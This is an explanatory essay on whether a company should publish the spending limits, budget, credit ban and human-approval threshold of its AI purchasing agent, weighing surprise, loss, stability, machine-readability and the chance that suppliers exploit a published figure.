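A company deciding whether to publish a limit should ask:

1. Would the limit surprise people who deal with an agent in this role?
2. Could exceeding it cause a large loss?
3. Is it likely to stay the same for months?
4. Can the other side's software read and apply it when the agent makes a deal?
5. Could someone exploit it?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, publishing the limit is probably not worthwhile. People already allow for an unsurprising limit, and absorbing small losses costs the company less than checking for them would cost its suppliers. A limit that changes constantly or that software can't apply will mostly cause mistakes. In these cases the company should enforce the limit itself and, if that fails, honour orders that gave the supplier no reason for suspicion.

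If the answers to the first four questions are all yes, the fifth determines what to publish. The company can publish a limit in full if revealing it would do no harm. If others could exploit the figure, the company should publish only that a certain kind of act needs confirmation. For example, a supplier who reads that "contracts longer than a year need a manager's confirmation" knows when to ask for it without learning what the company would pay.

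| Limit | Surprising? | Large loss? | Stable? | Readable in time? | Exploitable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 order cap | Often | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep private |
| Monthly budget | Yes | Sometimes | No | Only as a live balance | Yes | Keep private |
| Ban on credit terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Publish |
| Human approval above £50,000 | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Publish by kind of act or standard class |

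### The £10,000 order cap

The cap would surprise a supplier that regularly sells the company £18,000 of boxes. But the boxes still have some value to the company, so it will usually lose much less than £18,000 if the agent exceeds the cap. Publishing the cap, however, could raise the price of every order close to it. The company should keep the cap private and enforce it, and could let suppliers check whether individual orders are within it.

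A notice that "orders above a certain size need approval", with no figure given, is hardly better than a general disclaimer, because the supplier can't tell whether an £18,000 order is above that size.

### The monthly budget

Suppose the company publishes a budget of £40,000 a month. By the 20th its agent has spent £35,000, and it then orders £18,000 of boxes. The order is well within the published figure but takes the company £13,000 over budget. Publishing the budget has made things worse for the company, because the supplier can cite it as evidence that the agent had authority.

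It is better for the company to keep its budget private and have its own payment service track the running total of its spending. If the company published a live balance instead, every supplier would see how much it was buying and how much it had left to spend.

### The ban on credit terms

Businesses routinely buy from one another on 30 or 60 days' credit, so a supplier would expect an agent to be able to do the same. The German exclusion for loans is a useful precedent, but a company that bars its agent from buying on credit should still say so explicitly. The ban is stable, and a single yes-or-no field can express it. A seller learns only that the agent must pay when it orders, and very little about how much the company would be willing to pay.

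This ban could also have prevented the packaging dispute, where a £10,000 ceiling on the company's payment card didn't help because the supplier shipped on credit. If the supplier's software had received notice that the agent couldn't buy on credit, it would have charged the card before shipping, and the charge would have failed. Publishing the ban, which contains no figure, could have made the company's private cap much more effective.

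A supplier that ignores the notice and ships on credit should not be able to hold the company to the deal. But the company can't keep the boxes without paying for them. If it starts using them, it may ratify the order.

### Human approval above £50,000

The company may be willing to pay £70,000 once a manager agrees, so publishing this threshold reveals less about its budget than publishing the £10,000 cap would. But a seller that wants to avoid a manager's scrutiny might quote £49,900, and a thief would stay just below the threshold.

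The company could instead publish the kinds of act that need approval, such as contracts longer than a year or promises to buy only from one supplier. This wouldn't cover an ordinary order for £70,000 of boxes. A standard class could cover it by requiring human confirmation above £50,000 for every agent in the class. The company might privately require approval for orders of £20,000 or more, but the supplier would see only the £50,000 limit. If the agent placed a £30,000 order without approval, the company would normally have to honour it.

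Splitting an order should not get around the public threshold. A supplier that knowingly avoids the manager by turning a £70,000 quote into two £35,000 invoices should not be able to rely on the agent's authority. But if a supplier receives two separate £35,000 orders a month apart, it has no reason to suspect that an order was split.

The notice also needs to say how to get confirmation from a person, or from a system the agent doesn't control. If the company doesn't reply to a request to confirm a £70,000 order, the supplier should not treat the silence as approval. It can hold the boxes or sell them to someone else.
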